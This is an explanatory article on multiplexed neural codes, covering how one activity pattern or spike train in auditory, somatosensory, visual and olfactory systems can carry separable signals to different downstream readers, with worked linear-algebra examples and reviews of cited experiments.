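# Multiplexed neural codes: how one activity pattern can serve several downstream readers

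## What does it mean for several processes to read one activity pattern?

In a multiplexed neural code, one set of nerve cells, or even one train of impulses, carries several signals that other cells can separate. The term comes from telecommunications, where one line carries many calls at once. A well-studied example is the auditory nerve, which runs from the inner ear to the brainstem. Each of its fibres is the axon (the output cable) of one nerve cell. Fibres transmit spikes, electrical impulses that last about a millisecond and hardly vary in size, so a fibre must convey information through the timing and number of its spikes.

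During a steady tone, an auditory nerve fibre tends to spike at one point in the cycle of the sound wave, which is called phase-locking. Below 300 Hz (cycles per second), the fibre fires on almost every cycle. At higher frequencies it skips some cycles but keeps to its preferred phase, as *Discrimination of Low-Frequency Tones Employs Temporal Fine Structure* describes, and above about 4 kHz the phase-locking disappears. This limit varies with the species. *Evolutionary Convergence and Shared Computational Principles in the Auditory System* (Carr and Soares, 2002) puts it at about 8 kHz in barn owls and between 4 and 6 kHz in most other birds and mammals.

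According to *Synchrony-Division Neural Multiplexing* (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2023), the timing of a fibre's spikes carries the frequency of a tone, and the probability of a spike on each cycle carries its intensity. Each cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone lasts one millisecond. If a fibre fires on one cycle in five, it produces 200 spikes a second. If the tone grows softer and the fibre fires on one cycle in twenty, it produces 50. In both cases, the gaps between spikes stay close to whole numbers of milliseconds. A cell sensitive only to the number of spikes would respond to the change in loudness, while a cell sensitive only to their spacing would respond as before.

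Birds have cells of roughly these two kinds. Their auditory nerve projects to two cochlear nuclei in the brainstem, the nucleus magnocellularis and the nucleus angularis. Rezaei and colleagues describe the magnocellular cells as a high-pass filter, which lets rapid changes through and so extracts frequency, and the angular cells as a low-pass filter, which smooths rapid changes away and leaves intensity. Carr and Soares explain how the magnocellular cells achieve their precise timing. The nerve fibre ends in a large terminal on the cell body and releases its transmitter in a brief, synchronous burst. Fast receptors keep the resulting current short. Potassium channels that open near the cell's resting voltage then cut the response off, so inputs arriving at different moments have little chance to add up. As a result, the cell passes on the timing of spikes well but is poor at keeping a running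 total of them.

In a 1984 experiment cited by Carr and Soares, Takahashi and colleagues silenced magnocellular neurons with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Midbrain neurons that respond to a sound's position then lost their sensitivity to interaural time differences, the very small differences in when a sound reaches each ear. The result shows that the magnocellular pathway uses spike timing. It also suggests that "frequency" is a loose name for what the pathway extracts, because locating a sound depends on phase, the exact moment within the sound wave's cycle.

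The division of labour is less clean than the textbook version in other ways too. The nucleus angularis contains several cell types, so it probably does more than measure intensity. Each nerve fibre responds best to its own band of frequencies, so which fibres are active carries information about frequency, as does their timing. The share of spikes that lock to the sound rather than occur at random rises with sound level (Cariani and Baker, 2025, *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information*), so timing also carries some information about intensity.

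Mammals have a comparable arrangement. According to *Functional Development of Principal Neurons in the Anteroventral Cochlear Nucleus*, auditory nerve fibres supply both bushy cells and T-stellate cells, but bushy cells preserve the temporal structure of a sound while T-stellate cells encode how its amplitude changes over time. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem* describes these as two of several parallel pathways that begin in the cochlear nucleus, each of which extracts different features.

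### Patterns, readers and decoders

The simplest summary of a neuron's activity is its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, which experimenters usually average over tens or hundreds of milliseconds. But a single neuron rarely determines a downstream response on its own, so most questions about reading concern population activity, the firing of a group of neurons at one time, written as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) with one number per neuron. In *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code*, Prentice, Marre and colleagues (2016) recorded from 152 salamander retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond steps and wrote the activity pattern in each step as a list of 152 entries, with a one for each cell that fired and a zero for each cell that didn't.

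Two signals that look inseparable with one time step may be separable with a shorter one. A 1,000 Hz tone completes 20 cycles in 20 milliseconds, so steps of that length would erase its phase. To keep the auditory nerve's timing signal, an experimenter must use steps well below a millisecond and treat a series of successive vectors as the pattern.

One pattern reaches several places because axons branch. Most retinal ganglion cells send branches to more than one target, as Prentice and colleagues note, and in many species almost all of these cells connect to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the gaze. The branches of an axon normally carry the same spikes, so differences in what the targets extract must come from the strength of the connections and the properties of the receiving cells.

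A reader is any downstream process that takes the pattern as input and changes because of it, such as a target brain area or a muscle system. A reader need not understand the pattern. The readout is the function the reader applies to the pattern. The simplest readout is a weighted sum, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds the results.

With two neurons, A and B, an activity pattern is a point on a graph, with A's firing rate on one axis and B's on the other. A direction is a fixed proportion in which the two rates change together. A component is the part of the pattern that lies along a given direction or, with more neurons, within a subspace, the space spanned by several directions. If A fires at 30 spikes a second and B at 10, a reader that adds the two rates gets 40, and a reader that subtracts B's rate from A's gets 20. If both rates then rise by 5, the first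 reader gets 50 and the second still gets 20. Both readers receive input from both neurons, but they use different components of the pattern.

Each layer of an artificial neural network also produces a vector, a list of numbers called its activations, which later parts of the network take as input. The same definitions of direction, component, reader and readout apply.

A decoder is a function that an experimenter fits to recover some variable from the pattern, whether or not any reader in the system does the same. Cariani and Baker present recordings from 51 fibres of a cat's auditory nerve during a synthetic vowel. A histogram of the intervals between spikes, pooled across all the fibres, has peaks that correspond to the pitch of the voice (80 Hz, or one cycle every 12.5 milliseconds) and to the resonance that gives the vowel its quality (640 Hz, or about 1.6 milliseconds). Someone with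 the histogram could recover both, but that doesn't establish whether anything in the cat's brain does the equivalent.

Decoding a signal from neural activity shows that the signal is available, but not that any downstream process uses it. A decoder may recover much more information than downstream processes do. For example, according to *Auditory Frequency and Intensity Discrimination Explained Using a Cortical Population Rate Code*, spike times in the auditory nerve contain enough information to discriminate frequencies more finely than human listeners can, but timing degrades rapidly beyond the nerve. Single neurons in the primary auditory cortex cannot precisely follow frequencies above a few hundred hertz.

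In *Time Is of the Essence*, Cariani and Baker (2022) reserve the term "neural code" for differences in activity that the rest of the nervous system interprets and uses. They call anything short of that a candidate code. In their later survey, they ask for causal evidence, such as imposing a pattern of spikes by electrical stimulation and seeing whether the predicted percept follows. Cochlear implants provide some such evidence, since suitably timed pulses to the auditory nerve produce sensations of pitch.

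### Three situations that share the name "multiplexing"

Neuroscientists use "multiplexing" for situations that require different things of the readers. In the auditory example, different readers use different components of the same activity. *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type* proposes another case, in which ganglion cells of one type each signal an object's position within the small region of the visual field they cover, and also respond, sparsely but in synchrony, to changes far outside that region. A downstream neuron that detects synchrony across many ganglion cells could pick out the distant changes, while a different kind of neuron could read the position signal. The paper infers these two kinds of downstream neuron from simultaneous recordings of many ganglion cells, which provide evidence for both signals.

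The same neurons can carry different components of an activity pattern. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* discusses recordings from the prefrontal cortex of macaque monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of the same stimuli. Single neurons mixed colour, motion and the monkey's choice, but the three were separable across the population. Separate readers could therefore each use a different component, but a recording from one area cannot show whether they do.

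Two readers may also use the same component for different purposes. The auditory nerve may be an example. Neurons that receive input from both ears help to locate a sound by comparing the phase-locked spikes from the two sides. *Discrimination of Low-Frequency Tones Employs Temporal Fine Structure* argues that the brain also uses these spikes to tell one pitch from another. Researchers dispute this second use, and pitch might instead depend on firing rates. The upper limit of accurate pitch perception in humans is more than ten times the highest frequency that single neurons in the auditory cortex can precisely follow. The brain may convert timing into rates at an earlier stage, but given this gap, the presence of timing information in the nerve is not enough to show that the brain uses it to perceive pitch.

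A population can also alternate between messages. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to regions of the visual field large enough to contain more than one object. When two stimuli are present, some of these neurons fluctuate between coding one and coding the other. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* reports that these fluctuations occur in macaques only when the two stimuli form separate objects. A population can convey two things over a period in this way, and a single reader could receive both in turn.

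Several readers of one activity pattern can use different components of it, or they can share components. Alternation between messages matters here mainly as a possible source of error. If an experimenter averages over many seconds, a population that switches between two messages can look like one that carries both at once.

It is much harder to establish that two readers share a component of the pattern than that they use different ones. An experimenter can show that they use different components by finding a change in the pattern that affects one reader but not the other. If a disturbance affects both readers, it may have shifted two neighbouring components, one for each reader, that a more selective disturbance might have separated. With a few hundred recorded neurons and noisy data, two slightly different directions can be impossible to tell apart. The experimenter also has to show that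 the readers use the component for different purposes, which takes evidence about what each reader goes on to do. Two targets that receive the same signal and contribute to the same action would be an ordinary case of copying.

### Many uses or many contents

Even proving that several processes share a component of an activity pattern would not settle what that component represents. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state that represents something, from its content, what that state represents. In a sign on a shop door, for example, the ink is the vehicle, and the content is that the shop closes at six.

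One piece of information can have many uses. When a thermometer outside a kitchen window shows two degrees below zero, one member of the household might cover the seedlings, and another might allow extra time to scrape the car windscreen.

One vehicle can also have many contents. Suppose a note on a parcel gives the collection date as 4/5. A British reader takes this to mean the fourth of May, and an American reader takes it to mean the fifth of April. Both read the whole date, so the difference does not come from attending to different parts of the note. The writer presumably meant one of the two dates, so the other reader is wrong. A volley of spikes has no writer whose intention could settle what it means, which is one reason philosophers disagree over whether a pattern with several readers has several contents.

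If the brain uses the phase-locked spikes of the auditory nerve for both location and pitch, their content can be described in two ways. On one description, the spikes have a single content, the moments at which the sound wave reaches a certain phase, and two circuits use it differently. On the other, the spikes represent time of arrival for the circuit that locates sounds and the period of the wave for the circuit that extracts pitch. Both descriptions are compatible with the same spikes, connections and behaviour. Choosing between them depends on whether how a reader uses an activity pattern helps determine what the pattern represents.

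## How can readers extract different signals from the same neurons?

Two readers can take different signals from the same activity pattern by weighting the neurons differently. For example, one reader might add two neurons' firing rates while another subtracts one from the other. We can use linear algebra to work out when this is possible and what limits it.

Write the pattern as a vector r, with one entry for each of N neurons. Reader k applies a table of weights, the matrix W_k, and its input is

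y_k = W_k r

Each row of W_k produces one weighted sum, so a reader with three rows receives three numbers. If the pattern changes from r to r + v, the reader's input changes by W_k v. Directions v for which W_k v = 0 are the reader's output-null dimensions, and activity can change along them without affecting the reader. The directions at right angles to all of these are its output-potent dimensions. Every pattern is the sum of a null part and a potent part, and the potent part alone determines the reader's input.

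The number of potent dimensions equals the rank of W_k, which is the number of weighted sums left after discarding any that can be calculated from the others. The rest are null, so a reader that takes three independent sums from 100 neurons has 97 null dimensions. A change in r that lies within those 97 dimensions but has a potent part for another reader changes only the other reader's input.

A real neuron's output is not simply a weighted sum of its inputs, because neurons have thresholds and maximum firing rates. Null dimensions still exist, because input changes that leave the sum the same also leave the output the same. They may not exist if inputs interact before the cell adds them up, as inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite (a branch that receives a cell's inputs) can do.

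Experimenters seldom know the weights that a brain area applies to its inputs, so Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) chose the weights themselves in *Constraints on neural redundancy*. Three macaques moved a cursor through a brain-computer interface, which converted activity in the motor cortex into cursor velocity. Of the ten dimensions in which the activity mainly varied, two controlled the cursor (the potent dimensions) and eight had no effect on it (the null dimensions). The distribution of activity in the null dimensions depended on activity in the potent ones, even though it could have varied independently of the cursor's movement. A dimension that is null for one reader therefore may not be free to carry an unrelated signal to another.

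### Two signals in two neurons

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give a small example in which two neurons both respond to two features of the world, X and Y:

n1 = X/2 + Y/2

n2 = X/2 − Y/2

When X is 8 and Y is 2, the neurons fire at 5 and 3. A reader with weights (1, 1) adds the rates and gets 8, the value of X. A reader with weights (1, −1) subtracts them and gets 2, the value of Y. Neither neuron alone determines X or Y. For example, n1 would also fire at 5 if X were 6 and Y were 4.

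If Y rises to 4 while X stays the same, the rates become 6 and 2. The difference doubles to 4, but the sum is still 8, because the pattern has moved along (1, −1), the summing reader's null direction. Similarly, a disturbance that raises both rates equally causes an error only in the summing reader's output. Hacohen and Vishne consider this important because a population can then misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly.

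Firing rates cannot fall below zero, so in this example the magnitude of Y can never exceed X. When X is 8, Y can range from −8 to 8, but when X is 1, Y can range only from −1 to 1. One signal can thus limit the range of another even though neither reader's input contains the other's signal.

### When readers overlap

The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal (at right angles), which makes the two signals easy to separate. Suppose instead that reader 1 has weights (1, 0), so it receives only the first neuron's activity, and reader 2 has weights (0.6, 0.8). If the first neuron's rate rises by 1 and the second's stays the same, reader 1's input rises by 1 and reader 2's by 0.6. If this change is meant as a signal to reader 1, the 0.6 is crosstalk, an unwanted change in one reader's input caused by a change meant for another.

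Crosstalk can be avoided even when readers overlap. The change (0.8, −0.6) moves reader 1's input by 0.8 and leaves reader 2's unchanged, because the second neuron's fall cancels the effect of the first neuron's rise on reader 2 (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0). But this change has length 1, like the previous one, and moves reader 1's input by only 0.8. Moving that input by a full unit without crosstalk requires the change (1, −0.75), which has length 1.25.

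The change in activity needed to signal one reader without affecting the other grows steeply as their weights become more alike. If each reader's weights have length 1, a unit change along one reader's weights produces crosstalk in the other equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Sending the same signal without crosstalk takes a change whose length is one divided by the sine of that angle. The angle in the example is about 53 degrees. At 8 degrees, the change would have to be about seven times as large as one that ignored crosstalk, and the neurons might not have the range to produce it.

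The overlap also causes the readers to share noise. If the two neurons' rates fluctuate independently and by equal amounts, the inputs to readers 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, so the two readers tend to err together. The orthogonal readers' inputs would be uncorrelated under the same conditions.

*Amplitude modulations of cortical sensory responses in pulsatile evidence accumulation* describes how interference could arise in the cortex. In its task, an animal chooses left or right according to the cues it has seen on each side. Many earlier studies of similar tasks found that neurons responding more to cues for one side also fire more when the animal is about to choose that side. Extra firing in cells that respond to right-hand cues could then come from either additional cues or an internally generated choice, and a downstream reader of those cells alone could not distinguish the two.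 The paper's own recordings departed from this pattern, so this ambiguity may not occur in the cortex.

### How many signals can a population carry?

The readers' inputs can all be set independently only if their weights are linearly independent, meaning that no row of weights is a linear combination of the others. N neurons allow at most N such rows, so the readers' ranks cannot add up to more than N. In the two-neuron example, the summing and subtracting readers already reach this limit. If a third reader receives only n1, its input is always half the sum of the other two readers' inputs. For example, it gets 5 when they get 8 and 2. The third reader's input therefore cannot change unless the input to at least one of the other two also changes.

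Staying below the limit is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that readers can receive different signals. Two readers with identical weights have ranks that add up to only two, but they would receive the same signal no matter how many neurons there were. The number of neurons may also overstate how many dimensions are available. Hennig and colleagues recorded 85 to 94 neural units, but worked within the ten dimensions that described the largest shared changes in their activity, and cited earlier evidence that activity cannot readily leave such a space. If so, ten is a better estimate of the capacity than ninety, at least over the course of an experiment.

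A group of neurons can carry more signals than it has neurons if the signals are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any one time. For example, two neurons can carry three signals whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. Each number is one neuron's activity relative to its resting rate, so it can be negative. Each signal has a reader with matching weights that responds only to positive input.

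If only A is active, its reader gets 1 and the other two get −0.5, to which they do not respond. If A and B are both active, their readers get 0.5 each and respond at half strength, while C's reader gets −1 and does not respond. If all three signals are active, they cancel and every reader gets 0. The linear limit still holds, because the three readers' inputs always add up to zero. The scheme works only because the readers have thresholds and the signals are rarely active together.

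Larger populations have more room for signals whose directions overlap only slightly. Two directions chosen at random among 100 neurons typically overlap by about 0.1, so 100 neurons could carry 1,000 signals with modest interference between any two. The interference accumulates as more signals become active at once. With four active at strength 1, a reader whose own signal is absent typically receives a spurious input of about 0.2, positive or negative, and about six of the thousand readers would pass a threshold of 0.5 by chance. With 25 active, the spurious input grows to about 0.5, and more than 150 readers would respond in error. Researchers who study artificial networks use the term superposition for carrying more signals than there are neurons.

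### Neurons that respond to several variables

Both neurons in Hacohen and Vishne's example respond to X and to Y, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. A reader with access to both neurons can still separate the two signals. Many studies now report that signals are separate across dimensions of activity rather than across neurons or brain areas, according to *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*.

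The example uses linear mixing, in which a neuron's response to a combination is the sum of its responses to the parts. A reader could extract X and Y just as well if each had its own neuron. Nonlinear mixing, by contrast, can let a simple reader extract signals it otherwise could not.

Suppose an animal hears a high or low tone and sees a light that is on or off. When the light is off, the animal should go right for a high tone and left for a low one. When the light is on, the rule reverses. Let a be 1 for a high tone and b be 1 when the light is on, and let each be 0 otherwise. The animal should go right when exactly one of them is 1. If one neuron signals a and another signals b, no weighted sum of their signals, compared with a threshold, can give the correct answer in all four cases. Suppose a sum above the threshold means "go right". The sum must be above the threshold when either variable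 alone is 1 but not when both are 0, so each variable must increase it. The sum is then even higher when both are 1, which wrongly sends the animal right.

A third neuron that fires only when both a and b are 1 solves the problem. The reader can then compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the animal should go right and 0 when it should go left. With two neurons, the four combinations of tone and light lie in a plane, and the third neuron moves one of them out of it. There are 16 ways to assign left or right to the four combinations. A weighted sum with a threshold can produce 14 of them from the first two neurons, and all 16 from the three.

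Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) review the theoretical work behind this idea in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*. They report that, for a given number of neurons, nonlinear mixing produces patterns with more dimensions than linear coding does, so the patterns can support many more readouts. Nonlinear mixing does not remove the limit on independent control. In the example, the third neuron adds no new information about the world, because the product ab follows from a and b, but it provides a product that a simple reader could not compute itself.

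It is less certain how much of the cortex works this way. The review describes recordings from the posterior parietal cortex, which lies between the sensory and motor regions, in rats that judged the rate of flashes, clicks or both. Few neurons responded purely to the choice or to the type of stimulus, yet a linear classifier (a decoder that uses a weighted sum) could easily separate the population's responses. This result shows mixing, but linear mixing could also produce it. The review says that recordings have shown only marginal linear mixing, but it also cites studies that found nonlinear mixing to be less common in the parietal cortex than in the prefrontal cortex. In one human patient, separate groups of parietal neurons represented different parts of the body, and mixing occurred only within each group.

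The number of variables a neuron appears to respond to depends partly on the experimental design. As Vaccari and colleagues point out, a neuron may seem to respond to one variable because the task varied too little else. The number also depends on what the experimenter treats as a single variable. A neuron that responds to position on a screen could be called selective if position counts as one variable, but mixed if horizontal and vertical position count as two.

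### Why decoding a signal does not show that anything reads it

The same algebra makes precise the gap between what a decoder recovers and what a reader receives. Mutual information, written I(S; r), measures in bits how much the pattern r reduces uncertainty about a stimulus S. If a reader learns about S only through r, then

I(S; W_k r) ≤ I(S; r)

A weighted sum can lose some or all of the information about the stimulus, but it cannot add any. In the two-neuron example, if X is fixed at 8 and Y is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the rates are either 5 and 3 or 3 and 5. An experimenter who records both neurons can always tell the two cases apart, so the pattern carries one bit about Y. A reader that sums the rates gets 8 in both cases, so the sum carries zero bits about Y.

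The inequality limits how much information about S a reader can get from r. The reader may have more information about S in total, since other neurons may also supply it. It may also get more from r than a particular decoder recovers, because a poor decoder, or one with access to only some of the neurons, can miss information that the reader uses.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, put the problem in terms of who receives the signal. They argue that most brain-imaging studies treat the experimenter as the receiver, when the question of interest is what the rest of the cortex can receive. Their illustration is a thermostat connected to a heater by a wire. One heater might stay on for as long as current flows. Another might switch between on and off each time a pulse arrives, and a third might respond to the precise timing of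 the pulses. Someone who measures the current has not yet learned what it tells the heater to do.

de-Wit and colleagues go on to say that a signal is information only if a receiver uses it. Mutual information requires no such thing, as it is defined for any two variables that vary together. Their practical point survives without the stronger claim, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow as a proxy for neural activity, provides a good example. Decoders can recover the orientation of a pattern of lines from fMRI of the primary visual cortex, V1, often by combining signals from the whole area. The next visual area, V2, is a likely reader of V1, but each of its neurons receives input from only a small part of it. A decoder that draws on all of V1 may therefore use a combination that no V2 neuron could compute.

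A failure to decode can also mislead. In an experiment by Dubois and colleagues, discussed in the same paper, researchers could not distinguish faces using fMRI signals from one part of the brain, even though single neurons there responded differently to different faces. Neurons with different preferences were probably spread evenly, so each measured patch contained a similar mixture.

Comparing a decoder's mistakes with a person's can help show which signals the brain uses. In another experiment that de-Wit and colleagues describe, Williams and colleagues decoded the category of a shape from several visual areas. The decoder tended to make the same mistakes as the participants only when it used signals from the lateral occipital cortex. This is better evidence than decoding alone, but it does not identify a reader, and there may be no area that combines signals from the whole lateral occipital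 cortex as the decoder did.

Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, assume that a percept depends on a weighted sum of firing rates and work out how neural activity and behaviour should then vary together from trial to trial. By measuring both together, an experimenter can estimate roughly how many neurons contribute to the percept and for how long the brain adds up their activity.

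### Measuring the information that behaviour uses

Panzeri and colleagues proposed the idea of intersection information, the part of the stimulus information in neural activity that also informs what the animal does. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, gave it a formal definition. For a stimulus S, a neural response R and a choice C, it is

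I_II(S; R; C) = min{SI(C: {S; R}), SI(S: {R; C})}

SI stands for shared information, the information about one variable that either of two others could provide. The formula takes the smaller of two SI values: the information about the choice shared by the stimulus and the neural response, and the information about the stimulus shared by the response and the choice. The first value alone might be positive for neurons that carry no information about the stimulus, because two unrelated variables can share information about a third. With the second included, the result can never exceed the stimulus information in the response, the choice information in the response or the information that stimulus and choice carry about each other.

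This is useful only if the animal makes some mistakes. If it always chose correctly, stimulus and choice would match on every trial, and activity related to one would look equally related to the other. Pica and colleagues analysed recordings from 299 neurons in the somatosensory (touch) cortex of rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers and were right about 77% of the time. They measured firing rate by giving every spike the same weight, and timing by giving spikes weights that varied with when they occurred and averaged zero. These two measures are orthogonal readouts of the same spike train, with weights assigned to moments in time instead of to neurons.

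They also compared the auditory cortex with the posterior parietal cortex in mice that reported whether a sound came from the left or the right. The table gives average information per neuron in thousandths of a bit.

| Recording, from Pica and colleagues | About the stimulus | About the choice | Intersection | Share of stimulus information used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat touch cortex, spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 | about 80% |
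| Rat touch cortex, firing rate | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | about 30% |
| Mouse auditory cortex | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 24% |
| Mouse posterior parietal cortex | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 73% |

In the rats, timing and rate were about equally useful for decoding texture, but timing was much more closely related to what the animals did. The difference between the mouse areas suggests the same thing less precisely, since the two percentages have standard errors of 11 and 24 points.

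Intersection information is correlational, so neurons can score highly because they vary together with others that drive the choice, as Pica and colleagues acknowledge. The measure also concerns one choice in one task, so activity that scores zero may still feed a reader involved in something else. The prefrontal recordings from monkeys that judged colour or motion may be an example, because the feature the monkey was meant to ignore had only a small influence on its choice, as Hacohen and Vishne note. To study a particular reader, an experimenter can replace the choice in the formula with activity in a second area. The result estimates how much stimulus information the two areas share, in the sense relevant to transmission. Either version of the measure needs an intervention to establish cause.

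Noise correlations show how far good encoding and good readout can come apart. These are fluctuations that neurons share from trial to trial when the stimulus stays the same. A reader can average away independent noise by combining many neurons, but shared noise remains. If every pair in a population of similarly tuned neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1, averaging can never reduce the noise variance below a tenth of a single neuron's, which ten independent neurons would achieve. (If two neurons prefer opposite stimuli, a reader can subtract one from the other and the shared noise cancels.)

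Neuroscientists therefore widely expected noise correlations to impair perception. *Correlations enhance the behavioral readout of neural population activity in association cortex* (Valente, Pica and colleagues, 2021) found, in recordings from the parietal cortex of mice, that correlations did reduce the stimulus information in the population. But correlations were higher when the mice chose correctly than when they chose wrongly. The animals' choices depended both on how much information the activity carried and on how consistent it was across neurons and over time. Correlations made the activity more consistent, which more than made up for the lost information.

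Correlated errors can reduce the information in a pair of neurons and still lead a reader to respond correctly more often. Suppose each neuron indicates the correct side on 70% of trials, and the reader triggers a movement only when the two agree. If their errors are independent, they agree on the correct side on 49% of trials and on the wrong side on 9%. If their errors are correlated, they might agree on the correct side on 60% and on the wrong side on 20%, and their information about the stimulus would fall from about 0.22 bits to 0.15. The reader then triggers more correct movements but also more wrong ones, so whether the correlation helps depends on how bad a missed response is compared with a wrong one. Valente and colleagues inferred how their mice read out the neurons from a statistical model of the animals' choices, and did not alter the correlations to see whether performance changed.

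## Can the same spikes carry different signals to different cells?

An axon sends the same spikes to all its target cells, so the cells cannot separate two signals in those spikes by using different synaptic weights. The weights only make each cell's copy larger or smaller. The cells can separate the signals if they respond differently to the timing of the spikes. For example, one cell might add up spikes over a tenth of a second, while another fires only if several spikes reach it within a few milliseconds.

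### Rate and timing

Vibrations on the skin, like sounds, have an amplitude and a frequency, and the touch system seems to encode both much as the auditory nerve does. In *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, Harvey, Saal and colleagues (2013) recorded 211 neurons in awake macaques while a probe vibrated against a fingertip at 50 to 800 Hz. The neurons were in areas 3b, 1 and 2 of the somatosensory cortex, which process touch in roughly that order.

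Firing rates rose with the logarithm of amplitude and, above about 100 Hz, hardly depended on frequency. Frequency affected the timing of the spikes instead. In area 3b, 86% of neurons phase-locked to at least some vibrations, compared with 43% in area 1 and 3% in area 2. Only 16 of the 211 neurons phase-locked above 200 Hz, some of them up to 800 Hz. A cell that adds up spikes over tens of milliseconds would receive the amplitude signal from such neurons, but a cell would have to be sensitive to timing differences of about a millisecond to receive the frequency signal.

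The phase-locking was loose. Vector strength, which measures it, is 0 if spikes fall evenly across the cycle and 1 if they all fall at the same point. Among the phase-locked neurons, it averaged 0.35 at 50 Hz and 0.18 at 800 Hz, so a downstream reader would probably have to combine many spikes to recover the frequency. Each neuron kept roughly the same preferred phase for simple and complex vibrations, which would make it easier to combine spikes from several neurons.

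To find out whether timing matters for perception, Harvey and colleagues asked eight people to rate how dissimilar the two complex vibrations in each pair felt. Differences in the macaque neurons' firing rates accounted for 41% of the variance in these ratings. Differences in the intervals between spikes, which reflect both rate and timing, accounted for 67%. The intervals lost this advantage when the researchers substituted artificial spike trains with the same gradual changes in rate but random timing.

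This evidence is indirect because it compares one species' neurons with another's judgements. The monkeys were judging the brightness of dots on a screen during the recordings, so the experiment could not show whether an animal judges vibrations better when its neurons phase-lock more tightly. Harvey and colleagues say that such a link would be more conclusive.

It is also unclear where the timing signal goes after area 1. If neurons in area 2 converted timing into rate, their firing rates should vary with frequency, but almost no neurons in any of the three areas showed such variation above 100 Hz. The conversion may happen elsewhere, or in neurons that the electrodes missed.

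Rate and timing are not fully independent channels. A weak vibration produces few spikes, which give a reader little evidence about its frequency. Consistent with this, people cannot perceive the frequency of a vibration they can barely feel. Below about 50 Hz, firing rate also carries information about frequency, and it predicts judgements of frequency better than timing does.

A spike train that carries two codes doesn't necessarily have two readers. According to *Perceptual uncertainty*, firing rate and spike timing both contribute to each judgement a rat makes about texture. A single reader could use timing to distinguish two textures that produce similar firing rates.

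### Synchrony

When many neurons share an input, an abrupt change in it can make them fire together, while a steady input leaves their spikes scattered in time. In *Differentially synchronized spiking enables multiplexed neural coding*, Lankarany, Al-Basha and colleagues (2019) proposed that neurons use this difference to send two signals. In an experiment outlined in a conference abstract (Al-Basha, Lankarany and colleagues, 2018), they applied steps of increasing force to the whisker pads of sedated rats and recorded from the somatosensory cortex. The start and end of a stimulus evoked highly synchronous spikes, and the stimulus's intensity did not affect their timing. The same neurons also fired asynchronous spikes at a rate that depended on intensity.

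Two kinds of cell could separate these signals. A coincidence detector, which fires only when many inputs arrive almost together, would respond to abrupt changes. An integrator, which adds up its inputs over a longer period, would respond to intensity.

Suppose 100 neurons project to both kinds of cell, and each fires 20 spikes a second at random times. About 10 spikes then arrive in any 5 milliseconds. If an abrupt change makes 60 of the neurons fire together, their spikes trigger a coincidence detector with a threshold of 30 spikes in 5 milliseconds. An integrator that counts spikes over half a second normally receives about 1,000, so the extra 60 raise its count by only 6%.

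The separation gets worse as the steady signal grows. If the neurons' background rate doubles, the integrator's count doubles too, as it should. But the coincidence detector now receives an average of 20 spikes every 5 milliseconds, and by chance it will receive 30 or more about four times a second. A higher threshold would prevent these false alarms, but the detector would then miss smaller changes.

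Lankarany and colleagues recovered both signals from the spikes of simulated neurons with a shared input. Decoding synchronous and asynchronous spikes separately worked as well as a statistical method that did not sort them first. Recordings from real neurons in vitro (outside the living animal) supported the result. However, the researchers did the sorting themselves. How other brain regions decode the signals is a question for later research, according to *neural code breakers*, a UHN Research news item about the work.

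Synchrony provides a separate channel only if it does more than follow the firing rate. Otherwise, a coincidence detector and an integrator receive much the same signal. In *Synchronous spikes are necessary but not sufficient for a synchrony code*, Grewe, Kruscha and colleagues (2017) compared two types of nerve fibre that carry electrical sensation in weakly electric fish, and concluded that neurons can fire synchronously without using synchrony as a code.

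Similar codes may exist in other senses. In the zebrafish olfactory bulb, which processes smells, firing rates across the output cells carry information about which odour is present. *Multiplexing using synchrony in the zebrafish olfactory bulb* found that giving more weight to spikes locked to a shared rhythm made the activity more informative about the odour's category.

Neurons in the auditory cortex form small groups that tend to fire together. *Information diversity in individual auditory cortical neurons* reports that a neuron's spikes can carry different information about a sound depending on which group they coincide with. A coincidence detector connected to one of these groups would therefore respond to only some of the neuron's spikes.

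### Two computations in one type of retinal cell

The retinal ganglion cells that signal both an object's position and distant changes also depend on synchrony. *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type* recorded from rat retinas with an array of 252 electrodes and focused on 25 cells of one type, which respond when light dims. A dark bar, 0.1 millimetres wide on the retina, moved at random across part of the array. Light most directly affects each of these cells within a central region about 0.29 millimetres wide, but cells as far as 0.67 millimetres from the bar also responded.

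Cells far from the bar fired together, largely regardless of the bar's exact position. Among pairs of cells more than 0.2 millimetres apart, responses had an average correlation of 0.53 if both cells were far from the bar and 0.02 if both were near it.

A simple model, which converts a weighted sum of the recent light pattern into a firing rate, predicted the responses of nearby cells well (correlation between predicted and actual responses, 0.79) but those of distant cells poorly (0.12). Predicting distant responses required a model in which many small regions of the retina each apply a threshold before the cell adds up their outputs (0.73). Such a cell responds when the bar sweeps quickly across many regions or when a large object flashes on, but its spikes carry little information about where the change occurred.

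Each cell could perform either computation. When the bar moved into the central regions of cells that had been far from it, the simple model predicted their responses well too. When one bar was in a cell's central region and another was far away, the cell mostly stopped responding to the distant bar. So at any moment the population carries both signals, but each cell carries mainly one.

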